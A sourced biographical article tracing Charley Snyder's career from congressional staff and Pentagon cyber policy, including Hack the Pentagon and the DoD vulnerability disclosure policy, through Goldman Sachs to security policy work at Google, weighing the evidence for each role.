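# Charley Snyder: career from US government cyber policy to head of security policy at Google

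## Education and posts, as the published biographies give them

Charley Snyder is the head of security policy at Google, where he works on the laws, government programmes and industry rules that affect computer security. He has also done the separate job of running a company's own defences. His earliest post on record was on the staff of a congressional committee. He then worked at the Pentagon and later managed security flaws for the bank Goldman Sachs before joining Google.

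Most of that outline comes from three short biographical notes. *Charley Snyder* on Lawfare, a site about national security law, dates from just after he left the Pentagon. *Charley Snyder* on InfoconDB, a database of security-conference talks, describes him in his Google job. The third is from the RSA Conference, a large yearly meeting of the security industry. People usually write such notes themselves, or at least send in the facts, so the notes are good evidence of job titles, which a former employer could easily contradict, but weak evidence of achievement. For instance, the InfoconDB note credits Snyder with helping to create and manage a government programme, which shows that he had a part in it but not how large that part was.

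The notes differ in detail but do not conflict. Only Lawfare gives his degrees and awards. Only the RSA Conference names Goldman Sachs, where InfoconDB has "a large financial institution", and the House committee, where Lawfare has just "the U.S. Congress". Lawfare and InfoconDB both connect Snyder with the US government's first bug bounty, which helps tie the two notes to the same person. A bug bounty is a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws within set rules and pays them for valid reports.

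Neither Lawfare nor InfoconDB dates any of his posts, so the dates below are mostly inferences.

| Post | Employer | Dates | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional staff member | House Committee on Homeland Security | Probably until 2013; start unknown | RSA Conference; Lawfare (as "U.S. Congress") |
| Senior cyber policy adviser, then deputy director of strategic cyber defense and capabilities | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Probably 2013 or later, until about the end of 2016 or later | Lawfare (deputy director only); InfoconDB (as "multiple roles") |
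| Affiliate, Cyber Security Project | Belfer Center, Harvard | Just after the Pentagon | Lawfare |
| Senior vice president, global head of vulnerability management | Goldman Sachs | Between the Pentagon and Google | RSA Conference; InfoconDB (bank not named) |
| Head of security policy | Google | Current post; start not given | InfoconDB; RSA Conference |

### Education and the House committee

Snyder has a B.S. from Cornell and a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown. Lawfare gives no year for either degree and no subject for the B.S. It could be in almost any science or in engineering, so he may have had technical training. The Georgetown degree is in policy, since security studies covers national security, including war, terrorism and intelligence, and not computer security in particular.

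On each House committee, the majority and minority parties hire separate staffs. A professional staff member is a policy specialist who prepares hearings, briefs the members and works on the text of bills for one of these staffs. According to Lawfare, Snyder worked on cybersecurity and counterterrorism in Congress. In 2013 the Homeland Security Committee had six subcommittees, including one for each of those subjects.

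The U.S. House of Representatives' report on the committee's activities in 2013 helps with the date. It lists a "Charles Snyder, Professional Staff Member" among six former members of the minority staff, then the Democratic staff. This is probably the same man, though nothing in the entry confirms it. The surname, job title and committee match, Charley is an ordinary short form of Charles, and the minority staff was small, with seventeen people still serving.

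If the match is right, Snyder most likely left the committee during 2013. In a report on a single year, "former" most naturally means that the person left within that year, and this report was finished after December 12, 2013, the date of a hearing it includes. The Congressional Directory for February 2014, from the government's printing office, GPO (2014), lists no Snyder on the committee's staff, which is consistent with a 2013 departure.

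The directory also seems to have been out of date. It still lists Michael Spierto on the majority staff, although the House report lists him as former staff, and it omits Cory Horton, whom the House report lists as a current member of the minority staff. If the directory was slow to update and had already dropped Snyder, he may have left some time before the end of the year. Two names are weak evidence for that, though, and no record shows when he started.

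The committee's hearings give an idea of the work. In March 2013 it held one on how the Department of Homeland Security divided responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure from cyber attack, and another on cyber threats from China, Russia and Iran. In May it took up the sharing of threat information with private companies. Its counterterrorism work covered al Qaeda's operations in Iran and Syria, and the risk of an attack like the one in Mumbai. The House report lists staff and hearings separately, so it does not show which of these Snyder worked on, if any, and he may have left before some took place.

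### The Pentagon and Harvard

Snyder next worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian staff that makes policy for the US Department of Defense. Its officials write the strategy and rules for operating networks and carrying out cyber operations, but generally leave that work to other parts of the department. Snyder was a senior cyber policy adviser and then deputy director of strategic cyber defense and capabilities. According to Lawfare, the deputy director developed strategy and policy for countering foreign cyber threats and protecting US networks. Snyder also worked on modernising the department's information security, which Lawfare describes as including its culture and processes as well as its technology.

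That second line of work included the Hack the Pentagon bug bounty pilot in spring 2016 and the department's vulnerability disclosure policy. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a standing public statement of how outsiders may test an organisation's systems and report flaws without facing legal action. It doesn't have to offer payment.

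Lawfare also lists two honours, the OSD Medal for Exceptional Civilian Service and a 2016 Difference Maker award from the SANS Institute, a company that trains security professionals. These carry more weight than a self-description because somebody else judged the work, but Lawfare does not give the reason for either. The SANS award came in the same year as Hack the Pentagon, though the date alone does not establish a connection.

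The two programmes help to date his time at OSD. The *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for clients, dates the launch of Hack the Pentagon to April 2016 and the disclosure policy to November 2016. Snyder was responsible for both, so he was at OSD in the spring of 2016 and probably stayed until about the end of that year or longer. Lawfare describes his service there as "several years", which is consistent with a move from Congress in 2013 or soon after. No published date rules out a gap between his jobs in Congress and at OSD.

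He then went to the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School that studies science and international affairs, where Lawfare lists him as an affiliate of the Cyber Security Project. The title doesn't show whether the post was paid or how much of his time it took. The project's director, Michael Sulmeyer, had come from the same part of the Pentagon. Harvard Kennedy School's *Dr. Michael Sulmeyer* records that he had been director for plans and operations for cyber policy in OSD, and was also a contributing editor of Lawfare. The two men may well have known each other from the Pentagon, but neither biography mentions the other man.

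### Goldman Sachs

At Goldman Sachs, Snyder moved from writing policy to running part of a company's defences. According to the RSA Conference, he was a senior vice president and global head of vulnerability management, and led the bank's zero-trust strategy. Lawfare's note ends with Harvard, so he must have joined the bank too late for the note to include the move.

Vulnerability management is an organisation's continuing work of finding, ranking and fixing the vulnerabilities in its own systems. Ranking matters because a large company nearly always has more known flaws than it can fix at once. Somebody has to decide which ones an attacker is most likely to use, then persuade the teams that own the affected systems to fix those first.

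A system designed for zero trust checks every request for access, even one from inside the organisation's network. Older networks tended to check people at the edge and trust whatever was already inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. For a bank with many old systems, a strategy for adopting zero trust is largely a plan for what to change first.

InfoconDB also lists Snyder as responsible for bug bounties and for relations with outside researchers who look for flaws and report them, which the RSA Conference leaves out. A Goldman Sachs job notice gives some idea of what this involves at the bank, though it describes a more junior and more technical job than Snyder's and does not mention him. Applicants need a deep technical understanding of vulnerability and threat management, and enough programming skill to help build tools that scan many systems at once. The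 bank prefers people who have run bug bounties or hunted for bugs in them. Whoever gets the job may no longer take part in bug bounties for money.

In May 2018, the bank became the first investment bank to launch a vulnerability disclosure policy, according to HackerOne. It fixed more than 23 vulnerabilities in the first year, and the work covered consumer websites including goldmansachs.com and marcus.com, its site for consumer loans. The bank's security team answered a report in as little as a minute and fixed a flaw within an hour, though the average fix came within two months.

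HackerOne published these figures in a customer profile, so they show the programme in a good light, but the average time to a fix is still not fast. The median across all HackerOne clients was 17 days, and for financial services and insurance it was 12. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, because a few very slow cases can raise an average a lot.

The sources do not credit Snyder with Goldman Sachs's 2018 policy, though they do support that he was in charge of this kind of work there at some point. Someone with his Pentagon experience might have been hired to set up such a policy, but no biography dates his arrival, so he may not have been at the bank in May 2018. HackerOne's profile does not name him, and its one quotation, about answering researchers quickly, is unattributed. HackerOne's *Goldman Sachs*, a page of material about the bank, does not mention him either. It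 offers a guide for financial companies that uses the bank's policy as an example, and a recording of a Goldman Sachs keynote at HackerOne's 2019 conference. The speaker was Phil Venables, the bank's former chief information security officer, according to johnk's *Security@ Fireside Chat*.

InfoconDB lists Snyder as responsible for bug bounties, but HackerOne's 2019 profile covers only a disclosure policy, which by HackerOne's definition pays researchers nothing. The bank may have started paying researchers later, or it may have run a private bounty, open only to invited researchers. Private programmes made up 79 per cent of the bug bounties on HackerOne's platform at the time, so it would not be strange to find no public trace of one. InfoconDB may also be using the term "bug bounties" loosely.

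### Google

InfoconDB describes Snyder's job at Google as applying the company's expertise and technology to public policy problems of online safety and security. The job returned him to policy work, this time for a company that governments regulate and consult. Royal Hansen, who led Google's engineering team for privacy, safety and security, also worked at Goldman Sachs before joining Google, according to U.S. Congress' *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025). That document gives no dates for Hansen's time at the bank and does not mention Snyder, so it is not evidence that the two worked together there or that one brought the other to Google.

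## Work at the Pentagon, from official records and colleagues' accounts

Snyder took part in the talks that led to Hack the Pentagon. They began years before the programme opened to hackers in April 2016. The fullest account is Decipher's *‘Drive It Like You Stole It’*, a 2021 oral history told by people who worked on the programme. Snyder is not one of the speakers, and everything in it about him comes from two colleagues, Katie Moussouris and Alex Romero.

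### How the idea became an order

Moussouris was chief policy officer at HackerOne, the bug bounty company. Michael Sulmeyer, then at OSD, heard her give a guest lecture at a joint Harvard and MIT event and invited her to brief the Pentagon. The audience included Lisa Wiswell, who later took over Sulmeyer's job. Moussouris also showed Wiswell and Snyder around ShmooCon, a hacker conference in Washington. For several years after that, she visited them at the Pentagon when she was in town and answered their questions about what a bounty should cover, how big it should be and how to prepare for one.

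Moussouris gives no dates, but if the talks went on for several years before 2016, Snyder probably had a Pentagon policy job by about 2014, which fits a move from Congress in 2013 or soon after. Her story also places him in the same small circle as Sulmeyer, whose Harvard project he later joined. In *Statement of Katie Moussouris*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Moussouris (2018) also said she had advised the department for years before the launch, which agrees with her other account but doesn't independently confirm it.

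Other people had come to the idea in different ways. Romero was the chief information security officer of the Defense Media Activity, which ran the websites that hackers would later test. He had already tried every scanning tool he could find on his own systems. About seven months before the pilot, as he remembers it, he asked his lawyers whether he could run a bug bounty, and they answered, "Oh, hell no." Wiswell's account, in The Christian Science Monitor's *The technologist convincing the Pentagon to love hackers*, starts with the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Within minutes of the news, hackers called her to ask for a legal way to help.

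These stories are compatible, since several people wanted a bounty and none had the power to order one. That changed in November 2015, when Ash Carter, the Secretary of Defense, launched the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists inside the Pentagon. Moussouris recalls Wiswell calling to say that the new team wanted a bounty as one of its first big public projects. Wiswell then moved to the team on loan, because it had special authority that would help her find a way to pay for one. She drafted a memo for Carter to sign, ordering the bounty and telling others in the department to work with her.

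The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* dates the approval to January 2016, about two months after the Defense Digital Service began. That is very fast for the Pentagon, and more plausible if Wiswell and Snyder had already done much of the groundwork, as Moussouris's account suggests. Not everyone was keen, even with Carter's order. Romero's superiors told him to take part but said the pilot didn't need to succeed.

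### The legal obstacle

The main American law against accessing a computer without authorisation is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from the 1980s. As Moussouris told the Senate, it gives no safe harbour to researchers who only want to report a flaw. Somebody who tested a Pentagon website uninvited could be committing a felony. The department usually threatened such people with prosecution, according to Nextgov's *Lisa J. Wiswell* (2016).

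Since the crime is acting without authorisation, a system's owner can remove the legal problem by giving written permission in advance. Wiswell described the whole programme as a legal mechanism for doing this, and said that anyone setting one up should talk to the lawyers first. The rules of the bounty gave outsiders their permission, while Carter's memo made the department's own offices cooperate.

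Those rules had to be exact, because anything they left out would still be unauthorised. For instance, bounty rules usually forbid a tester who finds a working password on one website from trying it elsewhere to show how far an intruder could get. Moussouris remembers that she and others had to persuade researchers to stop in a few cases, and says nobody ended up in court. The Defense Digital Service also had to settle with the department's lawyers how to pay bounties, how to check people's backgrounds and whether government employees could collect the money.

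Most of this was policy work, and a policy official like Snyder could have done a lot of it without touching the websites.

### The pilot and its results

The Department of Defense announced the pilot on 2 March 2016, as Pellerin reported in *DoD Invites Vetted Specialists to 'Hack' the Pentagon* (2016). Hackers would have to register and pass a background check, and critical systems were off limits. Officials wanted a target that was already under constant attack but held no personal or mission-critical information. They chose five public websites, which the department's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) lists as defense.gov, dodlive.mil, dvidshub.net, myafn.net and dimoc.mil.

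On Moussouris's advice, Wiswell had the military's own cyber commands run tests before letting outsiders in. HackerOne then hosted the challenge, sorted the reports and hired a firm to do the background checks. Using a company as an intermediary also helped with trust, since some hackers feared that the department wanted their details for a database. The Defense Digital Service held daily calls with everyone involved, and a team was ready to fix flaws as the reports arrived.

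SANS (2016) gave the 2016 Difference Maker award jointly to Wiswell, Snyder and Romero for Hack the Pentagon, and the award citation includes the pilot's results. The pilot began on 18 April and ran for 24 days. HackerOne helped recruit 1,410 hackers, and over 250 of them submitted reports. Of those reports, 138 were valid, and 61 hackers received payment. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers.

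That works out to about $1,090 per valid report, or roughly $540 counting only the bounties. The department received 1,189 reports in all, according to its fact sheet, so about one in nine was both valid and new. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start.

The SANS citation is not an independent check on these numbers. Several of its sentences match the department's fact sheet of 17 June almost word for word, so SANS, or whoever nominated the three, most likely copied them. HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* puts the bounties at $75,000, while The Record's 2023 history, *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*, puts them at about $100,000. The better number is $75,000, because HackerOne paid the money and its figure agrees with the department's.

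Carter said hiring a firm to do a normal security audit would have cost more than $1 million. His estimate is hard to assess because he gave no breakdown and nobody knows how many flaws such an audit would have found. The U.S. Digital Service describes the $150,000 as the contract cost, so that figure presumably leaves out the salaries of the officials who planned the pilot and the staff who fixed the websites.

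A better argument for the pilot is that earlier penetration tests (authorised mock attacks) by professionals had missed all 138 vulnerabilities, according to the U.S. Digital Service. Romero said his team had run plenty of its own tests to avoid embarrassment, and thought the sites were in good shape until the reports came in.

Still, five public websites were an easy place to start, and officials chose them partly because a mistake there would do little damage. Carter announced a second bounty in the Department of Defense's *Building on the Lessons Learned from Hacking the Pentagon*, where he contrasted the Army's recruiting sites with static ones "that aren't operationally significant". The pilot therefore can't show whether outsiders could safely test an internal network or a weapon system, where access is riskier and fixes may take far longer. The number of valid reports also doesn't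 show how serious the flaws were or how many remained.

By the fact sheet's own account, the pilot covered only public-facing websites. Its results don't support the fact sheet's prediction of success with "many or all" of the department's other security challenges. The department did later extend the method to sensitive internal systems, hiring a second company, Synack, to run bounties on them with a smaller group of highly vetted researchers, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*.

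### From the pilot to a standing policy

A bug bounty covers only certain systems for a limited time. Alex Rice of HackerOne recalls asking what would happen if a hacker in the pilot found a flaw in a Pentagon system it didn't cover. The department had no proper way to receive such a report, and the person sending it might be confessing to a crime.

Rice remembers HackerOne persuading the department, at the last minute, to add a disclosure programme to the pilot. Records from the time don't quite fit this account. In a statement of 17 June 2016, republished by the Belfer Center, Carter wrote that researchers had no way to report flaws and promised to create one in the coming months. It may well be that HackerOne offered the programme in the spring and the department adopted it only later.

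Carter assigned the Defense Digital Service to develop the policy, and the Defense Department consulted the Justice Department's criminal division. The consultation mattered because the Justice Department, not the Pentagon, decides whom to prosecute under federal law.

Snyder and Wiswell presented the policy to reporters on 18 November 2016, three days before it took effect. They said the need for a standard way to report flaws had become clear when the department released the pilot's results in June. The Department of Defense (2016) gives Snyder's title at the briefing as senior adviser for cyber policy. Lawfare lists deputy director as his most recent Pentagon post, so he probably got that job after the briefing and may well have stayed into 2017.

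Carter signed the policy on 21 November. In its central promise, which Threatpost quotes in full, the department said it would not start or recommend legal action against researchers who followed the rules. If anyone else took them to court, it would make it known that they had complied. This second commitment is weaker because the Pentagon could not stop another party from suing.

Anyone could take part, without vetting or pay. Federal News Network lists the main limits: researchers could not send staff deceptive emails, knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic, take data or publicise what they found. Submitting many poor reports could also count as a violation. The Department of Defense's *DOD Announces Digital Vulnerability Disclosure Policy and 'Hack the Army' Kick-Off* (2016) says the department wanted both kinds of programme because the policy kept a route open for reports about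 all its websites, while bounties drew researchers to the systems it cared about most.

The policy has lasted a decade longer than the pilot. In roughly its first year it brought in nearly 3,000 reports from more than 600 researchers, according to the U.S. Digital Service. Over 100 concerned high or critical vulnerabilities, including some that let an attacker run code on a Pentagon site or get past its login. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Overview* records that the department widened the policy in January 2021 from public websites to all its publicly accessible systems. Melissa Vice, the programme's director, told The Record that the change expanded its scope from 2,400 "units" to about 24 million overnight.

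The latest published count, in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), is 59,698 vulnerabilities from 5,749 researchers since launch, with 33,086 "actionable" reports. The larger number seems to include every submission, whether or not it proved to be a real flaw. If so, about 55 per cent of submissions were actionable, against one in nine in the pilot. The two rates may not be comparable, because the pilot's figure excludes duplicates and the bulletin doesn't define "actionable".

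Little of this growth can be Snyder's doing, as most of it came after he left. Staff processed the reports by hand until a tracking system began operating in the summer of 2018, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. The numbers do support the judgement behind the policy, that many outsiders would report flaws for free if they could do it safely. In 2020 the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian agencies to set up similar programmes.

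Moussouris has been more cautious about the bounties that Hack the Pentagon inspired. In her Senate testimony she asked Congress for fewer "Hack the x" bills unless someone first assessed whether each agency could sustain its defences. She argued that bounties were producing more people to find bugs but not necessarily more people to fix them. The pilot avoided this problem by having a repair team ready, and the department reported in June 2016 that it had fixed all 138 vulnerabilities.

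### Who deserves the credit

Lawfare's biography describes Snyder as "responsible for" both the pilot and the disclosure programme. Others also have strong claims to credit. Nextgov reported in November 2016 that Wiswell managed Hack the Pentagon, and the oral history gives her title as programme manager. The department's own article, *Defense Secretary Ash Carter Releases Hack the Pentagon Results* (DoD News, 2016), credits her team, the Defense Digital Service, with the initial idea and with carrying it out.

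The second half of that claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful. Moussouris and Romero both remember discussing a bounty before the Defense Digital Service existed, and Moussouris had already testified in 2018 that there were years of earlier talks. The team more likely adopted an idea that people at the Pentagon were already discussing, and had the authority to carry it out.

The SANS award is good evidence that Snyder was one of the main people involved, since SANS is an outside body and singled out only three. It also makes clear what his Difference Maker award was for. But the citation describes the programme, not what each of the three did, and gives only their offices: Wiswell at the Defense Digital Service, Snyder in OSD cyber policy and Romero at the Defense Media Activity.

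Romero credits much of the success to Wiswell and Snyder, who he says "did the bureaucracy hacking" that got the challenge approved, after which it was up to him to make it work. This is fairly convincing, because he could have claimed that credit himself. Moussouris calls the pilot a group effort and says Wiswell, Snyder and Romero were instrumental in calming nervous colleagues. Both are speaking warmly about people they worked with, and Moussouris's company won the contract.

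They were also speaking about five years later. People tend to remember who mattered on a project better than dates, numbers or the order of events, and Romero himself hedges about how long before the pilot he went to his lawyers. The 2016 records are more reliable for those details. But the recollections are nearly the only source on how officials persuaded their colleagues inside the Pentagon, since officials rarely publish such accounts.

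Even the recollections contain little about Snyder. The specific acts described in the oral history, such as bringing in the cyber commands and drafting Carter's memo, are Wiswell's. Nobody describes anything that Snyder did alone. That may be partly because Wiswell took part in the oral history and he didn't, but Moussouris told the story about the cyber commands, and she credited Wiswell.

Snyder most likely handled both programmes for the OSD policy office and worked with Wiswell to get the pilot approved, while Wiswell managed the pilot from the Defense Digital Service and Romero ran it on the websites. If so, "responsible for" fairly describes his duties, but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that he ran Hack the Pentagon alone. His part in the disclosure policy has firmer support from the time, because the department chose him as one of two officials to explain it to the press.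 Carter had assigned the policy to Wiswell's team, but none of these accounts identifies who wrote it.

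## Work at Google, from company publications

Snyder was already head of security policy at Google on 13 April 2023, when the company's blog published his post *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*, the earliest dated page with his title. No source gives the day he joined. In the post he announced a new advocacy group, a new legal fund and a change to company policy. These would normally take months to arrange, so he had probably been at Google for a while by then, unless colleagues did the preparation before he arrived.

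The latest dated page that calls Snyder head of security policy is a 28 February 2024 article in Google Cloud's security newsletter, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Venables and Snyder, 2024). (CISO stands for chief information security officer.) Searches under his name turn up no article, talk or quotation from 2025 or 2026. He may well still have the job, since the RSA Conference lists it as his current one, but speakers' biographies often stay online unchanged for years.

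The biographies describe the job only vaguely, as organising Google's expertise around public problems. In the 2024 article, Snyder wrote that most of his conversations about AI over the previous year, with policymakers, technologists and people who run operations, had been about its risks. This suggests that he spent much of his time talking to people outside the company's security teams, including people in government.

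No source identifies which part of Google Snyder works in. A Google advert for a security policy manager describes a group of security specialists inside Government Affairs and Public Policy, the department that deals with governments. The group covers cybersecurity, AI and international security, which seems close to Snyder's field, but the advert doesn't mention him. His post could instead be in Google's large engineering organisation for privacy, safety and security.

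### The measures of April 2023

Snyder began the 2023 post with a cycle he would have known well from managing vulnerabilities at a bank, in which somebody finds a flaw, the maker patches it, and then another appears. Poor repairs are part of the cause. Google had analysed the zero-days (flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix) that attackers were known to have used in 2022. Over a third were variants of flaws that makers had only partly patched.

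Google's white paper *Escaping the Doom Loop*, published with the post, gives the exact count as 17 out of 40. That includes only the attacks that somebody noticed, so the true share could be higher or lower. The paper also argues that zero-days get too much attention, because the average user faces far more risk from known flaws left unpatched on their device. It names no author, so it is evidence of the company's reasoning, not of Snyder's in particular.

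As one of the three measures, Google became a founding member of the Hacking Policy Council, a group of organisations that tries to influence laws on finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Snyder said Google did this because governments had begun to pass and propose laws requiring people to report some vulnerabilities to them privately. The white paper cites new Chinese rules and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

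Google mainly objects to the order in which people would learn about a flaw. Under some proposals, a company would have to tell a government before it had told customers or developed any protection. A researcher might have to tell the government before telling the maker. Each additional party that knows about an unfixed flaw could leak it, and a government might want to exploit it. In the white paper, Google also asks governments to publish how many vulnerabilities they disclose and how many they keep secret.

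These arguments are reasonable, but Google has a stake in such laws because it makes some of the world's most widely used software and would have to follow them. The Council also gave it a way to join others in opposing the ones it disliked. For instance, the white paper criticizes rules that would make companies report too much, such as routine scans of their public websites.

The second measure, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, is closer to Snyder's earlier work. The Pentagon promised in 2016 not to take legal action against researchers who reported flaws, but many other system owners have made no such promise and may respond to a report with a legal threat. The Fund helps pay for researchers' legal representation in such cases. Google provided the money to start it, but neither the post nor the white paper gives the amount.

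The Fund is for "good-faith" research, which the white paper defines as accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way that avoids harm to people. To qualify, a case must also advance cybersecurity for the public interest.

Snyder later discussed the Fund on a panel at DEF CON, a large hacker conference held every August. *The Hackers, The Lawyers, And The Defense Fund*, by Geiger, Opsahl and colleagues, describes the panel. It gives no year but calls the Fund a new resource, so the panel most likely took place in 2023. Harley Geiger, a lawyer at the firm Venable, led both the Fund and the Hacking Policy Council. Another speaker, the Stanford student Miles McCain, and some friends had faced a legal threat after they reported a flaw in a startup run by classmates.

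According to the panel's description, a fund might be useful even though free legal help already exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advises researchers for free, ideally before they start testing. For court cases, though, it looks for ones that could extend the rights of researchers in general. It tries to refer other people to outside lawyers, which is difficult when there is no money to pay the lawyers.

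The Fund could pay those lawyers, but its public-interest condition might exclude some of the same people. Someone with an ordinary dispute that would set no precedent could be turned down by both. A lot depends on how strictly the Fund applies the condition, which neither the white paper nor the panel's description discusses.

The panel's biography of Snyder has much the same content as the one on InfoconDB, which most likely copied it from the conference. If so, the two are one source, and InfoconDB's description of his job also dates from about 2023.

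The third measure was Google's commitment to disclose publicly when it has evidence that anyone has exploited a vulnerability in any of its products. Companies sometimes release a fix without mentioning that attackers are already using the flaw.

Knowing that attackers are using a flaw matters most to people who do vulnerability management, as Snyder had done at Goldman Sachs. It gives them a strong reason to fix that flaw first, and without that information an urgent patch can look like any other.

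The promise was probably a modest change for Google, because Snyder wrote that the company had always prioritised this kind of openness and was now making it an explicit part of its policy. Neither the post nor the white paper sets a deadline for disclosure. The white paper says makers should tell people "in a timely manner", and that disclosure is especially urgent when users can protect themselves and the news wouldn't give attackers a significant advantage. That is sensible, but it leaves Google to judge when to disclose. Outsiders would also struggle to catch the company breaking its promise, since Google will often be the only one with the evidence.

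These publications contain little information about what became of the three measures. By the time of the DEF CON panel, the Fund and the Council both existed and had a leader. None of the publications covers whom the Fund has helped, which laws the Council has changed or how consistently Google has kept its promise.

Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days in any company's products, gives makers a fixed time to act before it publishes what it found. The team will cut that time to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. In his 2023 post, Snyder presented the new measures as building on Project Zero's deadlines. But the deadlines limit how long a flaw stays private, while the 2023 promise is about disclosing attacks, and nothing connects Snyder with the new schedule.

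### The AI Cyber Defense Initiative

Snyder's article of February 2024 was about a programme that Google had launched earlier that month at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. The AI Cyber Defense Initiative consisted of a policy paper and five announcements:

- research grants worth millions of dollars to leading academic institutions
- the release of the source code of one of Google's AI models, to help organisations detect threats
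- a new group of 17 startups, working on AI for cybersecurity, in the company's startup programme
- the expansion of a $15 million programme of cybersecurity seminars to the whole of Europe
- a commitment to invest billions of dollars in secure infrastructure for AI in Europe

The infrastructure is by far the largest item, and is probably better understood as business investment than as a contribution to public security. Google sells cloud computing, and Snyder argued in the same article that organisations using cloud services would benefit most from AI in security. The grants, seminars and source code are closer to public goods. However, the article doesn't list who would receive the grants or give a timetable, so readers couldn't have used it to check progress later.

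Snyder mainly argued that AI could help defenders more than attackers if governments didn't hold defenders back. His example of such a restriction was a ban on training models with publicly available data, which companies would obey but criminals would ignore.

The policy paper, Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), has no author's name on its cover or at its end. Parts of Snyder's article match it almost word for word, including the warning that choices about governing AI could "shift the terrain in cyberspace in unintended ways". The 2023 post and its white paper also share whole passages. Snyder may have written all four, but it is just as possible that a team wrote the papers and that he or an editor adapted them into the shorter pieces.

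Snyder's signature shows that Google chose him to present these measures and that they fell within his field, but not that he thought of them. Both pieces are mostly in the first person plural, as company announcements usually are. Several of the measures, such as the seminars and the billions for infrastructure, must also have needed decisions by people well outside security policy.

Google still makes the 2024 paper's argument. Its current policy page, which includes material from 2026, uses the paper's subtitle, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, as its heading and repeats the line about a "once-in-a-generation moment". The page doesn't follow up on the five announcements. It also names no staff, so it doesn't show whether Snyder still works on the subject.

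### Colleagues at Google

Snyder's best-documented connection at Google is with Phil Venables, who was the CISO of Google Cloud. Venables introduced Snyder's 2024 article in the newsletter and called him "a Google expert on the intersection of security and public policy". This shows that they worked together on at least one publication, but not that Venables was Snyder's manager, since the newsletter covered Google security news in general and guests could come from anywhere in the company.

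Venables had also worked at Goldman Sachs. He was the bank's first CISO, for 17 years, according to *Phil Venables*, a biography from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. He then became chief operational risk officer, an operating partner in the bank's private equity business and a senior adviser. The biography doesn't date these jobs, and it gives his start at Google Cloud as 2000, which must be a misprint because the business didn't exist then. Snyder's dates at the bank are also missing, so he could have arrived before or after Venables left.

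Venables stopped being Google Cloud's CISO in 2025 and is now a strategic security adviser at Google. Chris Betz now has that job and wrote his first *Cloud CISO Perspectives* column as CISO on 15 June (Betz, 2026).

The evidence connecting Snyder with the other three people, Kate Charlet, Royal Hansen and Heather Adkins, is weaker. They are senior people in the same field at Google, but no joint paper, panel or reporting line connects any of them with him.

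Charlet's work is the closest to Snyder's. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), the record of a panel in Washington on 12 June, gives her title as senior director for privacy, safety and security policy. She told the audience that she leads Google's public policy teams for those subjects. *Kate Charlet*, an earlier biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, places her group in Government Affairs and Public Policy. If Snyder's post is in that department, he may report to her.

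Snyder and Charlet also both worked at the Pentagon. Charlet was at one time the acting Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for cyber policy, and anyone in that post during Snyder's time there would have been one of his superiors. FOSI doesn't say when she held it, so its account doesn't establish that they were there together.

At the June panel, Charlet argued, much as Snyder had in 2024, that AI could give defenders the advantage. She was more guarded about the near future and expected a difficult period first. In May, Google's threat researchers had reported that an attacker had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability, the first such case they had seen.

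Hansen is a vice president of engineering, though his exact current duties are a little uncertain. According to the biography he gave for a House hearing in December 2025, published by U.S. Congress, he had "most recently" led the privacy, safety and security team, which suggests he had moved on. But two months later he still had the title of vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hansen, 2026). The biography may just have been loosely worded.

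Hansen was a managing director for technology risk at Goldman Sachs. He also led application security, data risk and business continuity planning across the bank, according to *Royal Hansen*, a biography from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association. He then worked at American Express before joining Google, so he may have left the bank well before Snyder arrived there.

Adkins was still writing for Google on 3 December 2026, though her exact title is unconfirmed. *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (Adkins, 2026) backs official advice to move to encryption that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. She may also have worked on the 2024 initiative. In an interview published by Aspen Digital, a speaker identified only as "HA", which matches her initials, calls it "our AI Cyber Defense Initiative" and explains its aims. Even if the speaker is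 Adkins, the interview doesn't connect her with Snyder personally.

Adkins's statement and Charlet's panel in 2026 were the kind of public work that Snyder did in 2023 and 2024. Their doing it is only weak evidence that he had changed jobs, because Google has many people who can speak about security policy, and much of the work of advising a company on laws is never publicly credited to anyone.
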